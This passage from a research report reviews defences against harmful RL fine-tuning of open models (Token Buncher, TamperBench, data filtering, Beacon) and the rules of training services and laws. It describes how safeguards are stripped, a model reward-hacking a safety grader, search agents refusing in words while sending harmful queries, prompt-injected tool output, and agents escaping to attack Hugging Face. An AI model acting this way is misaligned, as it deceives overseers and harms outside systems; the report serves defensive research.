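The paper argues that a defended model's expected reward stays low whatever grader the attacker uses. This claim is too strong, because GRPO can train a model on even small differences in reward. The defence works because the refusals are alike, and the experiments show this for one kind of grader, which also supplied the harmfulness scores. Cao trained each subject separately and claims protection only within those subjects. Similar refusals can also be less helpful to users. Someone who asks about a poison because a child may have swallowed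 it, for example, would be better served by a refusal that mentions a poison helpline.

### Token Buncher

Token Buncher, a defence by Feng and colleagues, uses the same weakness of RL by lowering the model's entropy on harmful requests. It doesn't prescribe the form of a refusal. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. It is 0.69 for two equally likely words and falls to 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 99%. When entropy is very low, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, and if all the answers in a group are identical, none has an advantage over the others.

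A theorem shows that the size of an update can't exceed a constant times the square root of the average entropy. Cutting the entropy to a hundredth therefore lowers this limit to a tenth. The limit reaches zero only when the entropy does, so the theorem suggests that reducing entropy slows harmful learning but doesn't stop it completely unless the entropy is zero.

Their first attempt, which minimised the entropy directly on a set of harmful questions, didn't work well. After harmful RL, a defended Qwen2.5-7B still gave unsafe answers to 40.5% of the HarmBench questions, compared with 45% for an undefended one. The low entropy hadn't carried over to questions outside the training set. Token Buncher adds two things:

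- The developer lowers the entropy by RL, with low entropy as the reward. The model then practises on its own varied answers, including unusual ones, which helps the effect carry over to new questions. For harmless questions, the reward is for staying close to the original model.
- A component called the Token Noiser handles the words that the model would otherwise hardly ever choose. The preferred word keeps 99% of the probability, and the remaining 1% goes to all other words at random. If an attacker later forces the preferred word down, random words rise in its place and the answer turns into gibberish.

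The second measure is meant to make the model useless for harmful work if someone breaks its refusals.

Feng and colleagues compared Token Buncher with four earlier defences designed against supervised fine-tuning. (One of them is called SEAM but has nothing to do with the safety test of that name.) The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. The first two columns are for models attacked with GRPO, and the last two are for the same defended models without an attack:

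| Defence | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Correct answers, WMDP-evil | School mathematics | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 65.4 | 89.4 | 98.4 |
| RepNoise | 48.5 | 62.3 | 77.0 | 44.4 |
| CTRAP | 34.5 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 80.0 |
| Booster | 38.3 | 38.5 | 69.0 | 75.6 |
| SEAM | 42.5 | 53.3 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| Token Buncher | 0.8 | 8.0 | 87.6 | 96.0 |

The earlier defences made the model worse at ordinary tasks, and none withstood harmful RL for more than about 50 training steps. Token Buncher kept unsafe answers to 2% or less on each of two tests, for all three models in the study and all four RL methods. After being attacked, models defended by Token Buncher scored lower on the specialist questions of WMDP-evil than unattacked models with no defence, though refusals and gibberish lower the score even if the model still has the knowledge.

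### How far the protection extends

Feng and colleagues tried to break Token Buncher in several ways. Longer training, more varied sampling, larger groups and a reward that directly opposed the defence all left the unsafe rate at about 3% or less. Harmful questions wrapped in role-play and invented scenarios raised it to around 14%. When the researchers added some of these questions to the defence's training, the rate fell to 0.5% or less. This is encouraging for developers who can foresee what attackers will ask, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot correct the defence in copies already released.

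An attacker can also use supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't need varied answers from the model, before harmful RL. This brought back some harmful behaviour but damaged the model's general ability. Adding SEAM to Token Buncher increased that damage, so the two defences are more useful together, although SEAM alone had failed. Feng and colleagues write that Token Buncher is no "silver bullet" and that attackers may find better methods.

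Token Buncher and reward neutralization are both meant for a model's owner to apply before release, whether the owner is the developer of an open-weight model or a company that offers its own model for RL as a service. Both address deliberate harmful training, and for Token Buncher there is also a little evidence on accidental harm. After ordinary training on number puzzles, mathematics problems or people's preferences between answers, a model defended with Token Buncher gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the test questions, even when harmful RL followed. These were short question-and-answer tasks, so the results are only weak evidence about long training with tools.

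Neither defence addresses dual-use skills. Token Buncher is designed to leave the model able to learn new harmless tasks, which would presumably include capture-the-flag challenges.

### Tamper resistance in open-weight models

Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it survives changes to the model's parameters or internal activations. Developers usually simulate an attack during safety training and adjust the model so that the attack achieves less. Papers proposing such methods often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. But according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers carry out the attack.

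Attacks come in many versions, and a defence may have been tested against only a few of them. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models and tried 40 settings for each combination. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B with a published defence. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge, which excludes models that comply with every request but have lost the ability to carry it out.

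At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models. StrongREJECT scores answers from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the harmful answer is. Each model's worst score was above 0.74. The most damaging attacks usually combined harmful fine-tuning with trick prompts.

None of the nine attacks used RL, so TamperBench doesn't show how well these particular defences would work against training with a harmful grader. But an attacker will choose whatever works, so a defence that fails against supervised fine-tuning gives little protection even if it withstands RL. Outsiders have not tested Token Buncher in a comparable way, and the failures of earlier defences are a reason to wait for such a test before trusting it. SEAM, for example, failed in the experiments by Feng and colleagues, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple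 Attacks* (2026) describes SEAM and another method, TAR, as brittle even against simple variations of supervised attacks.

Counting steps can also make an attack seem like more work than it is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Its survey of technical reports found that developers of the leading open-weight models mostly don't publish tampering tests. As far as its authors knew, gpt-oss was the only such model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

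### Removing the knowledge instead

A model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge to answer it. Filtering pretraining data aims to keep that knowledge out of the model by removing documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining begins. Only the original developer can do this, since it means training the model from scratch.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering training data to remove knowledge related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text, and they resisted attacks better than the alternatives in all cases but one. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it weakened some other safeguards. Attacks on the models' internal activations were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice tests.

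There is reason to expect filtered models to resist harmful RL too, because RL strengthens answers that a model already produces occasionally, and a model that has never read about a procedure will seldom describe it correctly by chance. But this is only an argument, and resistance to supervised fine-tuning doesn't prove it, as the failures of the other defences under RL show. The filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI's partial filtering of biology data for gpt-oss-120b made no clear difference once the model's refusals were removed.

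An agent with tools such as a web browser can also look up information that was filtered out of its training data, so filtering protects only to the extent that the information is hard to find or hard to understand without background knowledge.

Filtering is the only one of these defences that addresses dual-use knowledge, and it does so by withholding that knowledge from everyone. In biology, a developer may be able to remove a narrow set of dangerous documents with little effect on most users. In cybersecurity, filtering would do more harm, because writing programs well requires knowing how they fail, and defenders would lose that knowledge along with attackers.

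### Environments that teach agents to refuse

Besides using inoculation prompting, developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model away from harm, by building environments that reward it for refusing or for asking before it acts. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, built one at the Chinese company Ant Group for agents that use tools. It covers malicious users and tools that return hidden instructions, such as text in a web page telling the agent to send someone's files elsewhere.

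The agent works in a sandbox that imitates real tools. The reward depends on the type of situation:

| Situation | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Harmless request | A correct tool call, without asking the user to confirm |
| Malicious request | A clear refusal and no tool call |
| Legitimate but risky request | Asking the user first, then acting only if the answer is yes |
| Tool output with hidden malicious instructions | Warning the user, then waiting for a decision |

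Without the first row, an agent could do very well by refusing or asking every time. The rule for malicious requests initially rewarded the model for making no tool call, which a program detected by looking for a particular tag. Although the environment was built for safety, it taught the model to hack this reward by attempting tool calls without the tag. Sha and colleagues then added a classifier that checks whether the reply is a refusal.

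The researchers report that the trained agents resisted threats from both users and tools much better, and used tools as well or nearly as well as before. Some of the improvement may come from the scoring. On two publicly available safety tests, they counted an agent as having recognised the threat if it asked the user for confirmation. That is sensible when the threat comes from a tool, because the user may well say no, but it does very little to stop a user who is the threat.

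During training, the simulated user answers the agent's confirmation requests with yes or no at random. This teaches the agent to respect the answer, but not to judge whether the person giving it should have the authority to decide. For dual-use tools, asking for confirmation can stop an agent from acting on a misunderstanding, but it doesn't stop an attacker who wants the action, because they will confirm it.

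GRPO can also stall when a developer uses it for safety, for the same reason that Token Buncher works. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt is unsafe. In a preliminary study with groups of eight answers, Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups were entirely unsafe. If 1% of answers are safe, the formula gives only a 7.7% chance that a group of eight is mixed.

Chen and colleagues' defence, Beacon, gives the model a written safe answer to imitate for each harmful request, so it can learn even when all its own attempts are bad. Beacon also concentrates updates on the attempts whose rewards differ most. For harmless requests, it uses separate rewards and penalises drift from the original model, to keep the model from refusing too much.

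Beacon was tested on four reasoning models. The average error combined the rate of harmful answers on three tests with the rate of wrongly refused harmless requests. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it fell from 39.1% to 16.1% with plain GRPO and to 6.3% with Beacon. That model refused 25.6% of the harmless requests after plain GRPO and 0.4% after Beacon. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain GRPO raised the average error from 22.6% to 24.9%, while Beacon cut it to 1.7%. Scores in mathematics and science held steady or rose.

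These tests covered written answers rather than tool use. A developer or training service could include such safety tasks in an agent's ordinary training, and they seem well suited to countering refusals that fade by accident. Some search agents kept refusing in words but sent harmful queries anyway, so the safety tasks would have to reward what the agent does with its tools. Neither method is designed to withstand someone who later trains the model with the opposite reward.

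## Rules on access to training services, environments and model weights

The rewards in a training run can't reveal whether an agent that learns to find software flaws will later repair programs or attack them. Somebody has to decide who may train what, and on which conditions. Four parties can do so:

| Party | What it can refuse or limit | Where its control ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training service | Accounts, tasks, training runs and use of the finished model | The customer downloads the parameters |
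| Host of shared environments | Publishing an environment or running it on the host's machines | Someone makes a copy |
| Publisher of model weights (another name for the parameters) | The release itself and the terms of the licence | Someone downloads the weights and ignores the licence |
| State | Duties for developers and penalties for misuse | Training falls below the legal thresholds or nobody notices it |

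### What Tinker asks of its customers

Tinker, the service that Huang and colleagues used for their attack, became generally available on 12 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit customers from using Tinker to break the law, promote violence or transmit malicious code. They also prohibit any use that the company, at its sole discretion, considers harmful or objectionable.

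Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to monitor customers by automated or manual review but accepts no obligation to. It can suspend a customer immediately for a violation. It describes no check that a task, grader or finished model must pass beforehand. The company may screen more than it discloses, but it did not block the run by Huang and colleagues.

Customers may also be able to download open models they have modified on Tinker. Suspending an account would prevent further training but would not affect a model the customer had already downloaded, so harmful models have to be detected before they are downloaded.

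Huang and colleagues hold the provider liable for preventing misuse, but Thinking Machines Lab makes the customer responsible. The customer promises not to develop an unlawful model and agrees to cover the company's losses from claims over the customer's training. This agreement determines which of the two pays, but not whether someone harmed by the model could sue the company, because that person never signed it.

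The company that runs Tinker bans harmful uses, with no exception for safety research, and also forbids benchmarking the service. Read strictly, these terms require outsiders to get the company's permission before testing whether Tinker stops harmful training.

### OpenAI's checks and the end of its service

OpenAI's equivalent, reinforcement fine-tuning, was open only to verified organisations and cost $100 per hour of training, according to VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini*. To verify an organisation, someone had to upload pictures of their ID and face. The process was fast and acceptance was immediate, according to the forum post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*. This check links a training run to a person, which may deter some attackers, but it doesn't show what they want the model for.

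OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes two safety checks. Before training, software screens the training and test data. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. Customers can use the model only through OpenAI, so they can't use it at all once it is blocked.

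According to OpenAI's documentation, the customer also supplies a grader, which can compare text, get a score from another model or run the customer's own Python code. The last two kinds can reward almost anything. If the questions look harmless, the data screening may find nothing wrong, and OpenAI has to rely on the test of the finished model. That test can detect both accidental and deliberate damage.

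But the 13 categories describe kinds of content, and an agent can do harm without writing any of it. The search agent trained by Yang and colleagues refused harmful requests in words while often sending harmful search queries, so a test of written answers could miss the problem. A model that has become better at breaking into computers might also pass, because none of the categories covers a model's skills.

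Screening training data has a similar limit. GPT-4o mini completed more harmful tasks after Hahm and colleagues trained it on harmless coding demonstrations. They used supervised fine-tuning, but a screening program would have found nothing harmful in the data whatever the training method. OpenAI's guide gives no figures on how many harmful models the company's checks catch, so we can't tell how well the checks work.

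OpenAI is closing its service. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and active existing customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning supported only one model, o4-mini, which is scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026 along with its fine-tuned versions, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI doesn't present the closure as a safety measure. The two services also differ in how long a model stays available, since a hosted model disappears when the provider retires it, while a downloaded one can stay in use indefinitely.

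Prime Intellect, one of the remaining rivals, offers hosted training that customers pay for by the processor-hour and that connects to the company's collection of environments, according to Sacra's company profile *Prime Intellect*. This could give it an advantage in detecting harmful training, because a company that also hosts the environment could read the grader. Huang and colleagues designed Bait for a provider that sees only the rewards.

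### Cyber tasks in shared collections

Harbor has published the clearest rules on cyber tasks among these hosts. The company runs agents' tasks in isolated containers, and in March 2026 it announced a self-service registry where users can share tasks with anyone (Harbor, 2026).

Harbor's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) permits capture-the-flag challenges and tasks that involve finding or exploiting flaws, as long as the target is part of the environment. Customers may not attack outside systems without authorisation, break out of the containers, or use attack tools developed there against systems they have no permission to test. The policy also permits tasks that try to provoke unsafe behaviour to measure it, but it forbids content that facilitates serious harm to people, even inside an environment.

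Agents that did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would break these rules both by escaping and by attacking an outsider. But the rules depend on where the attack takes place, and a skill learnt in the sandbox stays in the model's parameters. A customer could run permitted tasks on Harbor, keep the records and rewards, and train a model on them elsewhere. Using those records and rewards for unlawful activity would violate the policy, but Harbor would have difficulty detecting this.

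Harbor's *Terms of Service* (2026) make the customer solely responsible for the tasks, the grading scripts and the agents' actions. Harbor can stop a run or suspend an account. Its policy provides for investigating suspected violations, but not for reviewing tasks before users share them.

OpenEnv and the Environments Hub are less explicit. On its catalogue page, Hugging Face invites users to publish their own environments and states no rule on content. The listed environments include games, web browsing, financial questions and traffic control, and none of their descriptions mentions attacking computers. But several provide a general-purpose terminal or coding sandbox, to which users could add their own tasks.

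Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025), the announcement that opened the collection to everyone, doesn't mention screening or cyber tasks either. A contributor who reads only the announcement and the catalogue therefore won't learn whether an environment for offensive cyber work is welcome. The platforms may still have rules, since companies usually put their legal terms elsewhere.

Removing a published environment would have limited effect, because Prime Intellect distributes environments as Python packages that users can install on their own computers. An installed copy keeps working after the original is removed.

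### Licences for published weights

Thinking Machines Lab also publishes its own model weights. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers these weights and any modified version, and forbids using them to help create weapons capable of mass casualties, to facilitate attacks on critical infrastructure, or to create cyberweapons or malicious code.

Users may not remove a model's safeguards to do something the policy forbids. This seems to allow researchers to remove refusals to study how a model works. The ban on malicious code restricts researchers more, because it has no stated exception for authorised security testing. Training an agent to write working attacks for a capture-the-flag challenge is clearly allowed on Harbor, but doing so with these weights could break the ban.

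A company that releases model weights can't observe what people do with them on their own machines. A licence gives the company grounds to act against violators it can identify and gives law-abiding businesses a reason to comply, but it won't do much to stop somebody who already intends to commit a serious crime. The company has real control only before release, which is why OpenAI ran its worst-case test of gpt-oss then.

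### What the law requires of someone who modifies a model

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission explained when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. Its criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, a fixed number applies instead:

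| Original model | Computing that makes the modifier a provider |
|---|---|
| Known training computing C | More than C / 3 |
| Unknown, model with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Unknown, other general-purpose model | More than 10²³ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²² operations |

Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model has it if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A modifier who becomes a provider must document the changes, including the new training data. If the modified model has systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk.

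The attack that Huang and colleagues priced at $20 comes nowhere near these numbers. Wei and colleagues paid less than $36 for eight hours on an H100 processor, and at $4.50 per hour, $20 buys about 4.4 hours. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training, so the total is

4.4 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

The lowest threshold in the table is about 2,000 times higher, and reaching it at the same price would cost at least $40,000. The threshold for a model with systemic risk is about 200,000 times higher and would cost at least $4 million. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with a seven-figure budget, who could cross the lower threshold, but the customer of a cheap training service would not.

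The Commission uses the amount of computing spent on modifying a model as a sign of whether the modification has significantly changed what the model can do or the risk it poses. This is reasonable for added capabilities, which usually take a lot of training, but it works badly for lost refusals. Russinovich and colleagues removed most of GPT-OSS-20B's refusals by training it on one prompt. A threshold low enough to cover such a run would also cover almost every small business that adapts a model to its own documents, and most of them pose no comparable risk.

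Even a much lower threshold might not reach attackers, because the duties concern models that someone puts on the market. A criminal who trains a model for private use doesn't put it on the market, and would be unlikely to file the documents anyway. Ordinary criminal law applies to such a person, for example the law against breaking into computers.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't stay under the limit by splitting its training into stages. The Act does little about cheap attacks on small models, because a $20 training run adds less than a millionth of the limit. It's less clear how the count works for someone who slightly modifies another company's frontier model.

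Both laws put the main burden on the original developer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with them. OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better techniques may bring out more later. If other developers of open-weight models did the same, they would need to account for the abilities that further training can add.

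In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has voluntary guidelines called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, writes in its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that the guidelines take a marginal-risk approach. By that standard, removing refusals from one more small model adds little risk if similar models are already available, although Wallace and colleagues warned that small additions can accumulate.

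### The dispute over open environments

Prime Intellect makes the broadest case for publishing environments. It worries about a wave of start-ups that aim to build environments and sell them only to a few large AI developers, and it argues that open models will fall further behind if good environments stay expensive and private. It also argues that researchers outside those companies lack the tools to study the questions the companies consider most important. Prime Intellect sells computing and training, so it profits when more people use environments, but its argument about research still holds.

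Safety researchers can already use open environments, such as one in the OpenEnv catalogue with a deliberately exploitable reward. But outsiders couldn't rerun the training that preceded the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI's explanation of the breach remains largely untested. Independent investigators could do some of this testing if they had access to private environments, which wouldn't need to be published.

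Zhuo and colleagues published the cyber environment CTF-Dojo partly because they expect automated testing to help developers find flaws before attackers do. Musheno also wants defenders to benefit from capable models and warns against restricting such models too much.

In an article for CSIS, Musheno recommends structured access to highly capable cyber models, which means that a developer decides who may use them and for what. Musheno also proposes that developers disclose enough about their evaluations for auditors to check them, without publishing instructions that would enable misuse. These proposals concern models and tests, but the same reasoning could apply to an environment that teaches an agent to write working attacks, since somebody would need its tasks and grader to repeat the training.

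OpenAI already uses structured access for its cyber models. Its *Changelog* describes two tiers of the Daybreak programme, which approved defenders can use for explicitly authorised work. A host could restrict its most dangerous environments in a similar way and leave the rest open. This would exclude some legitimate users, especially students and independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them.

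Restricting access to cyber environments may also be less effective than it seems, because attackers without good environments might train on simulated attempts instead. Qwen3-32B improved about as much from *Cyber-Zero*'s simulated attempts as from attempts in CTF-Dojo's running environments. But *Cyber-Zero* used almost 20 times as many examples, so a restriction could still raise an attacker's costs.

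The environments most worth restricting are probably those with reliable graders for skills that are hard to simulate, such as attacking a well-defended network. Lee considers sound graders the scarce resource, and a scarce component is easier to control than one that a language model can produce in half a second. A host could also publish the environment but keep some of the tasks private, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did with 30% of AgentHarm. They did this to keep the test valid, and withholding a minority of the tasks would still leave an attacker with plenty to train on.

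Neither side has good evidence on whether public environments help attackers or defenders in practice. The experiments with CTF-Dojo show that such an environment can make an agent more skilful, but not whether attackers have used it or whether defenders have fixed more flaws because of it. Hosts could supply some of this evidence by publishing the number of cyber environment downloads, accounts suspended for misuse and flaws their users report to software developers.
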